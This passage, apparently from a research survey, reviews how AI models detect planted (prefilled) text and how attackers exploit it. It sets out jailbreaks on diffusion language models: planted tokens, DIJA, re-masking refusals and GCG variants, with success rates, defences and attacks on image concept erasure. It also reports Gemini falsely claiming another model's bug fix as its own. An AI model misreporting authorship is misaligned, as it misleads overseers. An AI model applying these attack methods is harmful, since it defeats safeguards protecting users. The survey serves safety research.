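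The question's wording made a large difference here too. On software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% with the basic question and 86% with one that explained how prefill attacks work and what signs to look for.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a working bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned most of its own successful repairs. If models are reluctant to claim a failed repair, they may also be reluctant to claim sabotage, which is another reason for caution about the 88%.

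Hidden formatting also showed that some transcripts contained another model's text. When the researchers reloaded saved conversations, their evaluation software added tags containing encoded message identifiers to text by GPT-5.2. The software's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested models received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. On chat transcripts, removing the tags changed how often it gave a particular answer by 24 percentage points. An evaluator who read only the transcript viewer could easily have mistaken the model's use of the tags for self-recognition.

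### Models rarely speak up unasked

Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 198 conversations from public datasets. In some versions, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another model. They asked each model how likely it was that the turn had a different source from the other assistant messages. Opus 4.6 did best; given one replaced and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more likely to have a different source about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than chance.

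None of the tested models had written the original conversations, so this test measures whether a model detects a change of author, not whether it recognises its own writing.

When the researchers only asked the models to continue, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation, the researchers had replaced a reply about a Holocaust denier with an irrelevant passage about LangChain, a software library. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked about it directly, but when asked to continue, it ignored the passage and returned to the original subject.

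When a model doesn't mention planted text, evaluators therefore can't conclude that it failed to notice. They also can't conclude from a correct answer to a direct question that the model would notice without being asked, because it can learn from the question what to look for.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model's predictions can reveal a difference between its own text and other text even if it says nothing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution:

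H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. Calculated with natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06.

A model's entropy is reportedly three to four times lower on its own text than on text from elsewhere. Part of such a gap can come from the kind of text rather than from who wrote it. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but the web pages also lacked chat formatting and covered different subjects.

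A fairer comparison used five models' answers to the same 20 questions, all placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This is evidence against the explanation that one model's answers were easier to predict. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not have lower entropy on the chat version's answers than on other models' answers.

The effect grows with size. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. To see when it arises in training, G. and Lindsey measured successive versions of OLMo-3 32B:

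- The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn.
- After direct preference optimisation, the advantage extended to the user's turn and to text with no chat formatting.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap further.

So the effect arises before the model has trained on its own output. G. and Lindsey don't have a full explanation, but part of it seems to be that models become less certain after a surprising token. If S is the surprise of the latest token, −log p(token), and H is the entropy just before it, the change in entropy is roughly:

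ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples its own text, S equals H on average, so the first term averages about zero. Text from another source often contains tokens the model considered unlikely, which makes S larger than H and raises the entropy. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for web text, but strongly negative in chat format, so entropy falls in a chat even when each token is about as surprising as the model expected. G. and Lindsey could also raise or lower the entropy by changing the activations that represent surprise, which suggests that those activations help cause the effect.

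A planted opening can be surprising even if the model wrote it in answer to another question. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a chat model usually settles on one of a few foods before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey started its answer with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The same happened with all eight topics they tried. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

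Low entropy on a text is not enough to make a model claim to have written it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claims to have written them. It claims its own one-sentence summaries about 85% to 88% of the time, but it is similarly confident about summaries by its base model.

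G. and Lindsey suggest that models' sensitivity to planted text could be used to defend against prefill attacks. They also warn that a model may not behave naturally after a prefill, even a well-meant one, which matters for developers who use planted text in training or testing.

### How a model answers when asked

G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does not use the same surprise signal when asked whether its answer was prefilled. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked for a verdict after it had finished.

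As a model reads, it stores information about each token that later tokens can consult. G. and Lindsey left the answer about haggis in place, but replaced the information stored for "Think of a food" with the information stored for the request to describe haggis. Before the change, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. In all eight topics, the opposite change made the model report a prefill when there was none.

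The change worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the change that overlapped with the representations of entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. This is the main evidence that spoken detection and lower entropy depend on different mechanisms.

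G. and Lindsey think the model compares the answer with an intention stored while it read the question. But their change replaces the stored question as well as any stored intention, so the model could instead be working out from scratch which answer the question calls for.

An earlier experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), kept the question the same. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He planted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

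He then repeated the test, but added activations that represent "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, activations for the planted word had a larger effect than activations for a random other word. Adding the activations after the planted word, during the follow-up question, did not have this effect.

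This suggests that the model uses something from before its reply when it judges whether the reply was intended. That could be a finished intention, or partly processed information from which the model predicts the reply again. The effect was strongest when Lindsey changed a layer slightly past the middle of the network. His other tests of introspection worked best about two thirds of the way through, so they probably involve different mechanisms from this one.

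The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and weaker in several other Claude models. Lindsey describes such introspective abilities as highly unreliable and dependent on context. In a related test, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on large open models, which could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. If the same holds for planted text, a model might correctly report that a reply was not its own but give a false account of how it detected this.

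## Planted tokens in diffusion language models

A chat model only adds words after planted text, but a masked diffusion language model may also have to write the words before it. Researchers have tested this mainly on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaDA, its successor LLaDA 1.5, Dream and MMaDA.

### A reply filled in over four steps

Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the reply has eight positions. At each of four steps, the network predicts every empty position and the sampler keeps two of the predictions. The middle column shows a normal reply. In the right-hand column, someone changes "closed" to "open" after the first step. (The example is invented.)

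| After step | Normal reply | Reply with a planted word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ closed on □ □ □ | □ □ □ open on □ □ □ |
| 2 | □ it is closed on □ □ □ | □ it is open on □ □ □ |
| 3 | No it is closed on Mondays □ □ | Yes it is open on Mondays □ □ |
| 4 | No it is closed on Mondays all year | Yes it is open on Mondays until five |

The planted word is fourth in the reply, but it changes the first word as well as the last two. At step 3, the network predicts the first word from "it is open on", and "Yes" fits those words better than "No". In a chat model, a word planted in fourth place would come too late to change the first.

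Planting works at any position because the network trained on texts with randomly masked tokens, and a reply with a planted word is also a partly masked text.

The sampler then keeps the planted word in place. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, set out the usual rule for a single position. If α is the share of tokens that should be visible at a given point, then from one step to the next:

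P(an empty position receives a token) = (α_after − α_before) / (1 − α_before)

P(a filled position changes) = 0

For example, when the visible share goes from 25% to 50%, the sampler has a one-in-three chance of filling each empty position. The second line means that even if the network now gave "open" almost no probability, it would have to keep the word and fill the remaining empty positions around it.

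Safety training usually doesn't prepare a model for this. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, point out that such training teaches the model to refuse when the reply starts out empty. Planted tokens change the relevant probability:

P(harmful answer | request, planted tokens) > P(harmful answer | request, empty reply)

Training can push the right-hand side close to zero without changing the left-hand side much. Ordinary safety training leaves a similar gap in chat models.

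### One token from a harmful answer

Yamabe and Sakuma measured how few planted tokens can redirect a reply. At one chosen step, they replaced the network's whole draft with a harmful answer written by a model without safety training. The sampler kept its usual share of that draft and masked the rest again, and the network then finished the reply. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with 128-token replies and one new token per step, so replacing the draft at the first step left a single planted token.

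That one token raised LLaDA's rate of harmful replies from 2% to 17%, averaged over three runs. (The paper's text gives 21%.) The rate was 44% with four planted tokens and 89% with 16. LLaDA 1.5 gave similar results. MMaDA answered 80% of the requests harmfully even without an attack.

The sampler picks which tokens to keep at random, so a planted token can be any word from the harmful answer and need not be an agreement such as "Sure", although Yamabe and Sakuma describe the planted tokens as affirmative. The rates for many planted tokens are harder to interpret because the judge reads those tokens as part of the reply, and with 32 of them, a quarter of the reply is the attacker's text.

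An attacker who can change only the request can exploit the same weakness. GCG, which searches for a harmful suffix, requires calculating how likely a harmful answer is. This is hard for a diffusion model because the sampler can reach the same reply by a huge number of routes. Yamabe and Sakuma instead search for a suffix that makes the harmful answer likely in the network's first draft. They use this draft to derive a lower bound on the answer's final probability, assuming that the answer never becomes less likely than it was at the start.

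Their version succeeded on 58% of requests with LLaDA and 50% with LLaDA 1.5. A version of GCG that estimated the final probability by repeated sampling succeeded on 20% and 12.5%, respectively, and took about 20 times as long.

### The same sentence at different positions

An attacker can plant text anywhere in the reply, but some positions are much more effective than others. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted one short sentence in an otherwise empty 128-token reply and varied its position. They used an agreement for the safety-trained models and a refusal for the base models. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that received a harmful reply.

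| Model and planted sentence | Nothing planted | At the start | One eighth in | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, agreement | 1% | 94% | 72% | 51% | 38% | 30% |
| Dream, agreement | 2% | 74% | 32% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86% | 8% | 17% | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66% | 11% | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |

The agreement still made LLaDA far less safe when planted three quarters of the way through the output, but it hardly affected Dream when planted at the middle or later. The effect may weaken at later positions partly because a sentence planted three quarters of the way through leaves fewer than 32 tokens for a harmful answer.

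The text before and after the planted sentence isn't always consistent either. In one of the paper's examples, LLaDA's response opens with an apology and a refusal, but after the planted agreement it starts listing steps. The same thing happened in chat models when Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful text after the start of a refusal.

### Planted text throughout the reply

DIJA, an attack by Wen and colleagues, alternates fixed phrases with gaps and does not hide the harmful request. Across the four models, classifiers judged that the attack succeeded on 47% to 61% of HarmBench requests and 79% to 90% of JailbreakBench requests. Without an attack, the HarmBench rates were 18% for LLaDA and zero for Dream.

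When Wen and colleagues instead counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the rates were between 94% and 100%. So many HarmBench replies contained no refusal but weren't harmful enough for the classifier to count them as successes. Two defences that rely on safety instructions in the prompt made little difference to the attack.

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) showed that attackers can also take the planted text from a chat model. Jailbreaks designed for chat models mostly fail on diffusion models. AutoDAN, for example, succeeded on only 1% to 13% of HarmBench requests when the researchers applied it directly. They then used AutoDAN to get harmful answers from a chat model, masked most of each answer, including any openly harmful words, and had the diffusion models fill in the rest. This succeeded on 61% to 77%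 of requests. When the answers came from a weaker attack on the chat model, the success rate was 22.5% to 42%.

In a simpler test without the extra masking of harmful words, LLaDA gave harmful replies to 98% of requests when 30% of the answer was masked and to 86% when 90% was masked. The 86% rate is stronger evidence about the model than the 98% rate, for which the attacker had supplied most of the harmful answer. With 90% masked, a tenth of the words, spread across the reply, was usually enough to prevent a refusal. The attack is less useful in practice than these rates suggest because the attacker must already have a harmful answer to the request.

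Success rates for DIJA vary widely between studies, even on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) also ran the attack to test a defence. The table compares undefended models.

| Study | Judge | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamabe and Sakuma | GPT-4o | 92% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss, averaged | 86% | 36% |
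| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 81% | 88–90% |
| Gan and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 5% |

Two people read the replies behind LLaDA's low figure in the last row and found only 12% and 14% of them harmful, so the judge can't explain the figure. Almost all of LLaDA's safe replies to DIJA in that study opened with a standard apology, which would be difficult if fixed phrases ran through the whole reply. The researchers may therefore have given the model an empty reply to fill after the attacker's text. Whatever the reason, comparisons between defences are reliable only within a single study.

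### Replacing a refusal that has already begun

The rule that filled positions never change also protects refusals. Singh (2026), in *Re-Mask and Redirect*, tested an attack that breaks this rule. The model starts a reply normally and usually fills in several refusal words early. The attacker then masks the beginning of the reply again, writes a short agreement there and lets the model continue. This requires write access to the unfinished reply, which anyone who runs an open-weight model has.

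On 159 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with LLaDA, 74% with LLaDA 1.5 and 82% with Dream. Neither of its two steps worked alone on LLaDA. When Singh only re-masked the refusal, the model nearly always wrote another one, and 4% of replies were harmful. When he only planted the agreement, it overwrote some of the refusal words but left others after it, and 6% of replies were harmful. Refusal words that are already fixed can therefore outweigh a planted agreement.

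The success rate depends heavily on how the agreement is worded. On LLaDA, five wordings gave rates from 21% to 95%. Agreements that name the topic of the request succeeded 76% of the time in the paper's main test but only 28% in its comparison of wordings. Reply length also mattered on LLaDA, where success fell from 94% with 64-token replies to 52% with 512-token replies, in which the planted words make up a much smaller share. On Dream, it stayed between 84% and 90%.

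Singh also planted the same kind of opening in a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on 72% of requests. The judge gave the highest harm score to 62% of LLaDA's replies and 44% of Llama's. Singh attributes this difference to LLaDA's ability to read text on both sides, but the models also differ in their training.

### Whether denoising makes replies safer

Other results suggest that generating text by diffusion is safer. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaDA 1.5 with GCG and succeeded on only 16% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with about 50% in earlier work on the chat model Llama-3-8B. LLaDA sometimes produced words such as "Sure" in early drafts and later replaced them with a refusal. With the standard sampler, the model can replace only words that the sampler has not yet kept.

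At each step, they sampled several replies and measured the share without a refusal phrase. Call this share D. Under GCG, it tended to fall as denoising went on. They explain this with an assumption:

D after the step ≤ α × D before the step, with α below 1

If D starts at 0.9 and α is 0.95 at every step, after 32 steps D is at most 0.9 × 0.95³², or about 0.17. More steps would therefore give the model more chances to return to a refusal.

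The argument that later steps gradually correct an attack can't hold for planted tokens that stay in the reply. The argument is about a single disturbance, but a planted token is part of the network's input at every step. This is probably why 16 planted tokens were enough to defeat LLaDA in most cases, even though more than 100 steps remained.

He and colleagues found that an attacker can also remove the advantage without planting tokens, by placing the harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking task, such as completing a structured document. The attack succeeded on 86% of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA, 87% with LLaDA 1.5 and 33% with Dream. In these attacks, α stayed close to 1, so the later steps corrected almost nothing.

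Even for ordinary jailbreaks, the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The 16% for GCG is low partly because the attack suits diffusion models poorly, since Yamabe and Sakuma's version reached 50% on the same model. Another jailbreak, PAIR, got harmful answers from LLaDA on only 18% of requests, but 66% of the replies contained no refusal phrase, so many of the failures were probably poor or irrelevant answers rather than refusals. He et al. also compared models with different safety training, so they can't isolate the effect of diffusion.

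### Training the model to write around planted tokens

Most of the proposed fixes change what the network predicts and leave the planted tokens where they are. Yamabe and Sakuma's method, Recovery Alignment, applies the idea of recovery training in chat models to replies with scattered gaps:

1. Take a harmful request and a harmful answer to it, and mask most of the answer.
2. Let the model fill in the masked positions.
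3. Score the finished reply with a reward model that rates safety and usefulness.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The number of harmful tokens left visible grows steadily during training, so the task gets harder. Starting with a large number worked poorly because the model rarely produced a safe reply to learn from. If the number grew too large, the model learned to get rewards by writing meaningless text.

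The table shows the rate of harmful replies from LLaDA on JailbreakBench. The middle column is the same reinforcement learning with nothing planted.

| Attack | Original model | Nothing planted in training | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planted token | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| 4 planted tokens | 44% | 22% | 1% |
| 16 planted tokens | 89% | 77% | 8% |
| 32 planted tokens | 97% | 92% | 51% |
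| DIJA | 92% | 82% | 36% |
| GCG on the first draft | 58% | 25% | 11% |
| PAIR | 44% | 26% | 10% |

Comparison with the middle column shows that most of the protection against planted tokens comes from training on contaminated replies. This training also helped against attacks that change only the request. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful reply passes through a stage where some harmful tokens are visible, which gives the model another chance to detect them.

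The planted tokens remain in the reply even when the model recovers. In the paper's illustration, a recovered reply reads "Sorry Lastly I cannot", where "Lastly" is the planted word. This limits what training can achieve, because hardly any coherent refusal fits around planted tokens that make up a large part of the reply. DIJA still succeeded 70% of the time on MMaDA, which started with weaker safety training.

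LLaDA's average score on 11 general benchmarks was 52.2% before the training and 52.6% after it, but its score on one programming test fell from 22% to 17%. None of the 11 benchmarks measures over-refusal.

### Stopping at any position and step

A2D, a method by Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to respond to harmful content by predicting an end-of-text token. It applies random masks during training so that the model learns to do this at any position and step. According to Singh, this reduced DIJA's success rate from over 80% to almost zero. Like Recovery Alignment, A2D changes the model's predictions without changing its sampler.

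Singh trained LLaDA with A2D, using code from A2D's developers, and then ran his own attack on it. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 76% on the undefended model. He suggests that when an attacker erases the beginning of the undefended model's wordy refusal, some words remain and make the model less likely to continue the planted agreement. The A2D-trained model stops silently, so it leaves no such words. He didn't test this by removing the leftover words from the undefended model's replies, so the explanation remains uncertain.

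A2D's success against DIJA still stands despite this result, because the two attacks require different access. DIJA supplies fixed text and lets the model fill the gaps, while Singh's attack interrupts generation and rewrites what the model has already produced. An attacker with that much control could also try other ways around the defence.

### Changing predictions without retraining

Yusuf and colleagues change what the model prefers while it is running. Their Safety-Aware Denoiser compares the unfinished reply with a collection of 500 to 1,000 known unsafe texts. It then moves the network's prediction away from what those texts would suggest:

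new prediction = prediction + β × (prediction − unsafe prediction)

If the network gives a word a probability of 0.3, the unsafe texts give it 0.8, and β is 0.5, the new value is 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.8), or 0.05. The unsafe prediction is an average over the collection, weighted toward texts that match the visible tokens. β increases as the match gets closer. The exact formula would ignore any text that differed from the reply in even one visible token, so the researchers use a looser version.

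They report that the method substantially reduces unsafe output, including under jailbreak attacks. Its protection against planted text should depend on how much that text resembles the collection, so it might do little against an attack like Gan and colleagues', which masks the openly harmful words and leaves mostly harmless ones visible.

### Fixing refusal words sooner

Wang, Shi and colleagues propose a sampler that doesn't change the model's predictions or give it any new ability to revise. They noticed that refusal words often appear in a model's drafts even when the final reply is harmful. In 98% of LLaDA's harmful replies, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but sampling kept such a word in only 4%. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in harmful replies and 21 in safe ones.

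The 98% may be too high because the list of refusal words for LLaDA includes common ones such as "but", "information" and "provide". The researchers removed words that were also frequent in harmless replies, but they checked this only on programming problems, where such words are probably rare.

Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), keeps a refusal word early if it meets three conditions for three steps in a row:

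- Refusal words together have enough probability at that position.
- They have more probability than words that signal compliance.
- At least one of them is among the most likely predictions.

RAEC's gains are modest. On HarmBench, harmful replies fell from 29% to 23% with LLaDA and from 10% to 5% with Dream. Under DIJA, they fell from 41% to 34% with LLaDA and from 27% to 13% with Dream. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed. RAEC relies on the same rule that protects planted text, since a refusal word it keeps early can't disappear later. But it can't remove an attacker's words, and it needs an empty position near the start of the reply.

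### Reopening suspicious tokens

Lee and colleagues' method lets the model revise text that the sampler has already fixed. They first checked whether harmful tokens lose their effect as denoising continues. In successful attacks on LLaDA, they looked at positions whose activations indicated harm when the sampler fixed them. The activations still indicated harm at 80% of these positions after 32 steps and at 72% after 96 steps.

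The defence has two parts. Throughout generation, it uses the model's activations to score how harmful the unfinished reply looks. When the score passes a threshold, it shifts the model's predictions by adding a direction associated with refusals to the activations at the empty positions, and it adds more of this direction as the score rises. After the first 32-token block, a small classifier checks the reply. If the block looks unsafe, the defence masks all of it again, along with 80% of the prompt, and the model starts over.

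For LLaDA on JailbreakBench, the defence reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 41% to 23%. The success rate of a fixed harmful prefix fell from 33% to 1%, but that of DIJA fell only from 86% to 63%. On Dream the defence had almost no effect on DIJA, which succeeded 36% of the time with and without it. Over-refusal rose slightly on the two LLaDA models and fell on Dream. The defence increased the computation needed for LLaDA by about 20%.

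With the extra push towards refusal removed from the defence, DIJA succeeded on 74% of requests with LLaDA. With prompt masking removed instead, it succeeded on 82%, close to the 86% for the undefended model. Reopening a block therefore does little if the model rewrites it from the same harmful context. In Singh's test, by contrast, the model could see only its own refusal when he reopened the start of a reply, and it refused again almost every time.

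Masking the prompt also hides the user's request. On Dream, raising the masked share from 60% to 100% reduced DIJA's success from 78% to 27%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. But with the request hidden, the model may write something unrelated, which would also count as a failed attack.

An earlier defence, *DiffuGuard* (Li, 2026), also masks some tokens again and uses the model's activations to guide the correction. Li reported that it cut the average success rate of six attacks on four models from 47.9% to 14.7%. Lee and colleagues got much weaker results with it. On JailbreakBench, it reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 34% with LLaDA but raised it from 19% to 42% with Dream. Evidently, masking tokens again at the wrong time can remove a refusal as well as a harmful answer.

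A host could also check the unfinished reply for tampering. Singh first tried counting the masks, since their number should never increase from one step to the next. This caught only 7 of 50 attacks, because the planted words filled most of the positions the attacker had reopened. Comparing the start of the reply with the model's earlier predictions caught all 50, with no false alarms. Someone who runs the model themselves can leave out either check.

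### Tests of commercial models

Among these studies, only He and colleagues tested a company's closed model, Google's Gemini Diffusion. They placed ten JailbreakBench requests inside larger tasks, and five led to unsafe output. They entered the requests by hand because the model had no public programming interface. Since they changed only the prompt, the test doesn't show how the model handles planted tokens.

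Mercury 2, a diffusion language model that Inception Labs launched commercially in February 2026, lets developers watch the unfinished reply as it changes. Singh considers this a possible route for attacks like his but did not test it. His attack also has to replace tokens in the unfinished reply, and watching them doesn't let a developer do that.

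## Planted seeds, half-finished images and inpainting in image diffusion

The standard sampler for a masked diffusion language model keeps a planted word to the end. An image diffusion model can keep planted content only in part. A user can add noise to a supplied picture before the model starts, and more noise lets the model depart further from the picture.

### Adding noise to a supplied picture

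An image diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into noise. If x₀ is a clean picture, its noisy version at stage t is:

x_t = a × x₀ + √(1 − a²) × noise

The noise for each value in the picture is a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight a falls from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (pure noise).

Generation normally starts from pure noise, but *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can also start partway. A user might paint a bedroom in a few coarse strokes. The program adds noise to the painting, and the model runs only the remaining denoising steps. The noise hides the flat brush strokes, which no photograph would contain, but leaves the large areas of colour. The model then produces a realistic bedroom with roughly the same layout.

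The starting point ranges from 0, which returns the painting unchanged, to 1, where the painting has no effect on the result. Higher values make the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting. For reasonable paintings, Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. A blank white picture needs more noise because it is so far from any realistic picture. They also describe a version that keeps chosen parts of the picture fixed, as inpainting does.

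### When the prompt wins

A small example shows how much noise it takes for a prompt to overrule a planted picture. Suppose that a picture is a single number. Churches have values centred at +3 and barns at −3, both with a variance of 1. Someone plants a typical church, but the prompt makes a church a 1 in 100 case. (The numbers are invented.)

After noising, the churches are centred at +3a and the barns at −3a. Both still have a variance of 1, since a² + (1 − a²) = 1. The evidence that a noised value x gives for a church is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities:

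log [P(x | church) / P(x | barn)] = [(x + 3a)² − (x − 3a)²] / 2 = 6ax

The planted church typically ends up at x = 3a, where this evidence is 18a². The prompt contributes log(1/99), or about −4.6. Adding the two gives:

log-odds of a church = 18a² − 4.6

When a² is below about 0.26, this is negative and the prompt wins. The table gives the chance that a model with perfectly accurate predictions turns the typical noised point back into a church.

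| a² | Evidence from the picture | Log-odds of a church | Chance of a church |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16.2 | 11.6 | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 0.35 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.26 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | −3.7 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |

Bayes' rule applies here as in the odds example for "Sure, here is how to". But noise can weaken the evidence from a picture, whereas a chat model receives every planted word intact.

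Near the tipping point, the outcome depends a good deal on the random draw of noise. The noised value varies by about 1 in either direction, which changes the log-odds by 6a, or about 3 when a² is 0.26. The chance of a church can then be about 96% with one draw and 5% with another, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model overrides a picture.

The evidence is usually much stronger for real pictures because they differ in thousands of values at once. If the two centres were at +30 and −30, the evidence would be 1,800a², and the prompt would outweigh it only when a² was below about 0.0026. A planted layout can therefore survive even when the picture looks like pure noise to a person.

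### Critical windows

In the table, the church goes from nearly certain to rare over a fairly narrow range of noise. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) study such critical windows, the few steps in which a generative model settles a particular feature of its output. They analyse an experiment much like SDEdit, in which a model generates a picture of a cat, then regenerates it after noise is added. The experiment tests whether the result is still a cat.

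Their main theorem compares nested groups, such as tabby cats, all cats and all animals. It starts with a tabby and adds an amount of noise that meets two conditions:

- Noised tabbies look almost the same as noised cats in general.
- Noised cats still look clearly different from other noised animals.

The noise has then erased what kind of cat the picture showed, but not that it showed a cat, so the regenerated picture is close to a random draw from all the cats the model can produce.

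The theorem measures the difference between two groups by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the first distance is at most ε and the second is at least 1 − ε², the regenerated pictures are within this distance of a random cat:

ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

Here W is the ratio of other animals to cats in the model's output. The same result holds for text, because it requires only that each stage of noising depend solely on the previous one.

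For two equally common kinds of picture centred at +μ and −μ, the window lies around a = 1/‖μ‖, and its width does not depend on the number of pixels. With centres at +3 and −3, the window is around a² = 0.11. In the church example, the prompt overrides the picture at a lower noise level, a² = 0.26, because it makes barns more likely.

The theorem starts from pictures that the model itself would generate, so it doesn't directly cover a planted picture unlike any of them. The two conditions may also never hold at the same time, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

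### Critical windows in text

For a chat model, the equivalent of adding noise is deleting the end of a text. The model then writes a new ending. A story about a cat will probably still be about a cat unless the deleted part includes the first mention of the cat.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why jailbreaks that plant the first few tokens of a reply work, and why Qi and colleagues' recovery training works against these attacks. The explanation matches the odds example for text.

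They also looked for critical windows in reasoning, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 400 questions from each of seven datasets. They cut each answer at successive points, generated 100 new endings from each point, and measured what percentage reached the original final answer. A rise of more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next counted as a critical window. On competition mathematics, 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers had a critical window, compared with 30% for Phi-3 and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B.

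Answers with a critical window were less accurate for every model and dataset. For Llama on competition mathematics, the gap was 41 percentage points. This fits the idea that a mistake in a short stretch can determine the final answer, but the difficulty of the questions could explain much of the gap. If a question is so easy that the model always gives the same answer, no cut can produce a sudden rise in how often it gives that answer.

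### Half-finished pictures of erased concepts

Concept erasure usually works when a prompt simply asks for the erased concept, but it was less reliable when Lu and colleagues had the original, unerased model begin the image.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven erasure methods, ten kinds of object and three art styles. UCE, ESD-x and RECE edit the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. ESD-u retrains the whole image network, and STEREO finds adversarial prompts and trains the model to resist them. Gradient ascent and task vectors lower the probability of pictures that show the concept more directly.

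The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which shows how often the model still produced unrelated concepts correctly. An adversarial prompt is ordinary text that the attacker optimises to bring the concept back. A learned word is an artificial word that the attacker creates by optimising the model's text input directly.

| Erasure method | Adversarial prompt | Learned word | Original model ran 5 steps | Original model ran 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
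|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

For comparison, the classifier recognised the concept in 78% of pictures that the original model finished itself.

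Methods that resisted adversarial prompts did not always resist half-finished pictures. RECE stopped nearly all the adversarial prompts, but the concept returned in more than a third of pictures after 5 of the 50 steps. STEREO resisted adversarial prompts best and still worked well after 5 steps, but not after 10.

The church example suggests that this is because even a very low prior probability makes little difference when the evidence from the picture is strong enough. Suppose that erasure makes a church a one-in-a-million case whatever the prompt, which is a log-odds of −13.8. The model would then override the planted church whenever a² was below 0.77 if the centres were at +3 and −3, but only below 0.008 if they were at +30 and −30.

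Gradient ascent and task vectors resisted half-finished pictures best, but they also damaged the model more. After these methods, the model produced unrelated concepts correctly only 52% and 60% of the time, respectively, compared with 75% after UCE. STEREO caused similar damage.

Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer the prompt away from a concept from methods that make pictures of the concept improbable. Steering the prompt helps less when the partial picture already points to the concept. STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it resists prompts like the second group but often produces the concept when given a picture of it that is a fifth finished.

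### Inpainting as a test of erasure

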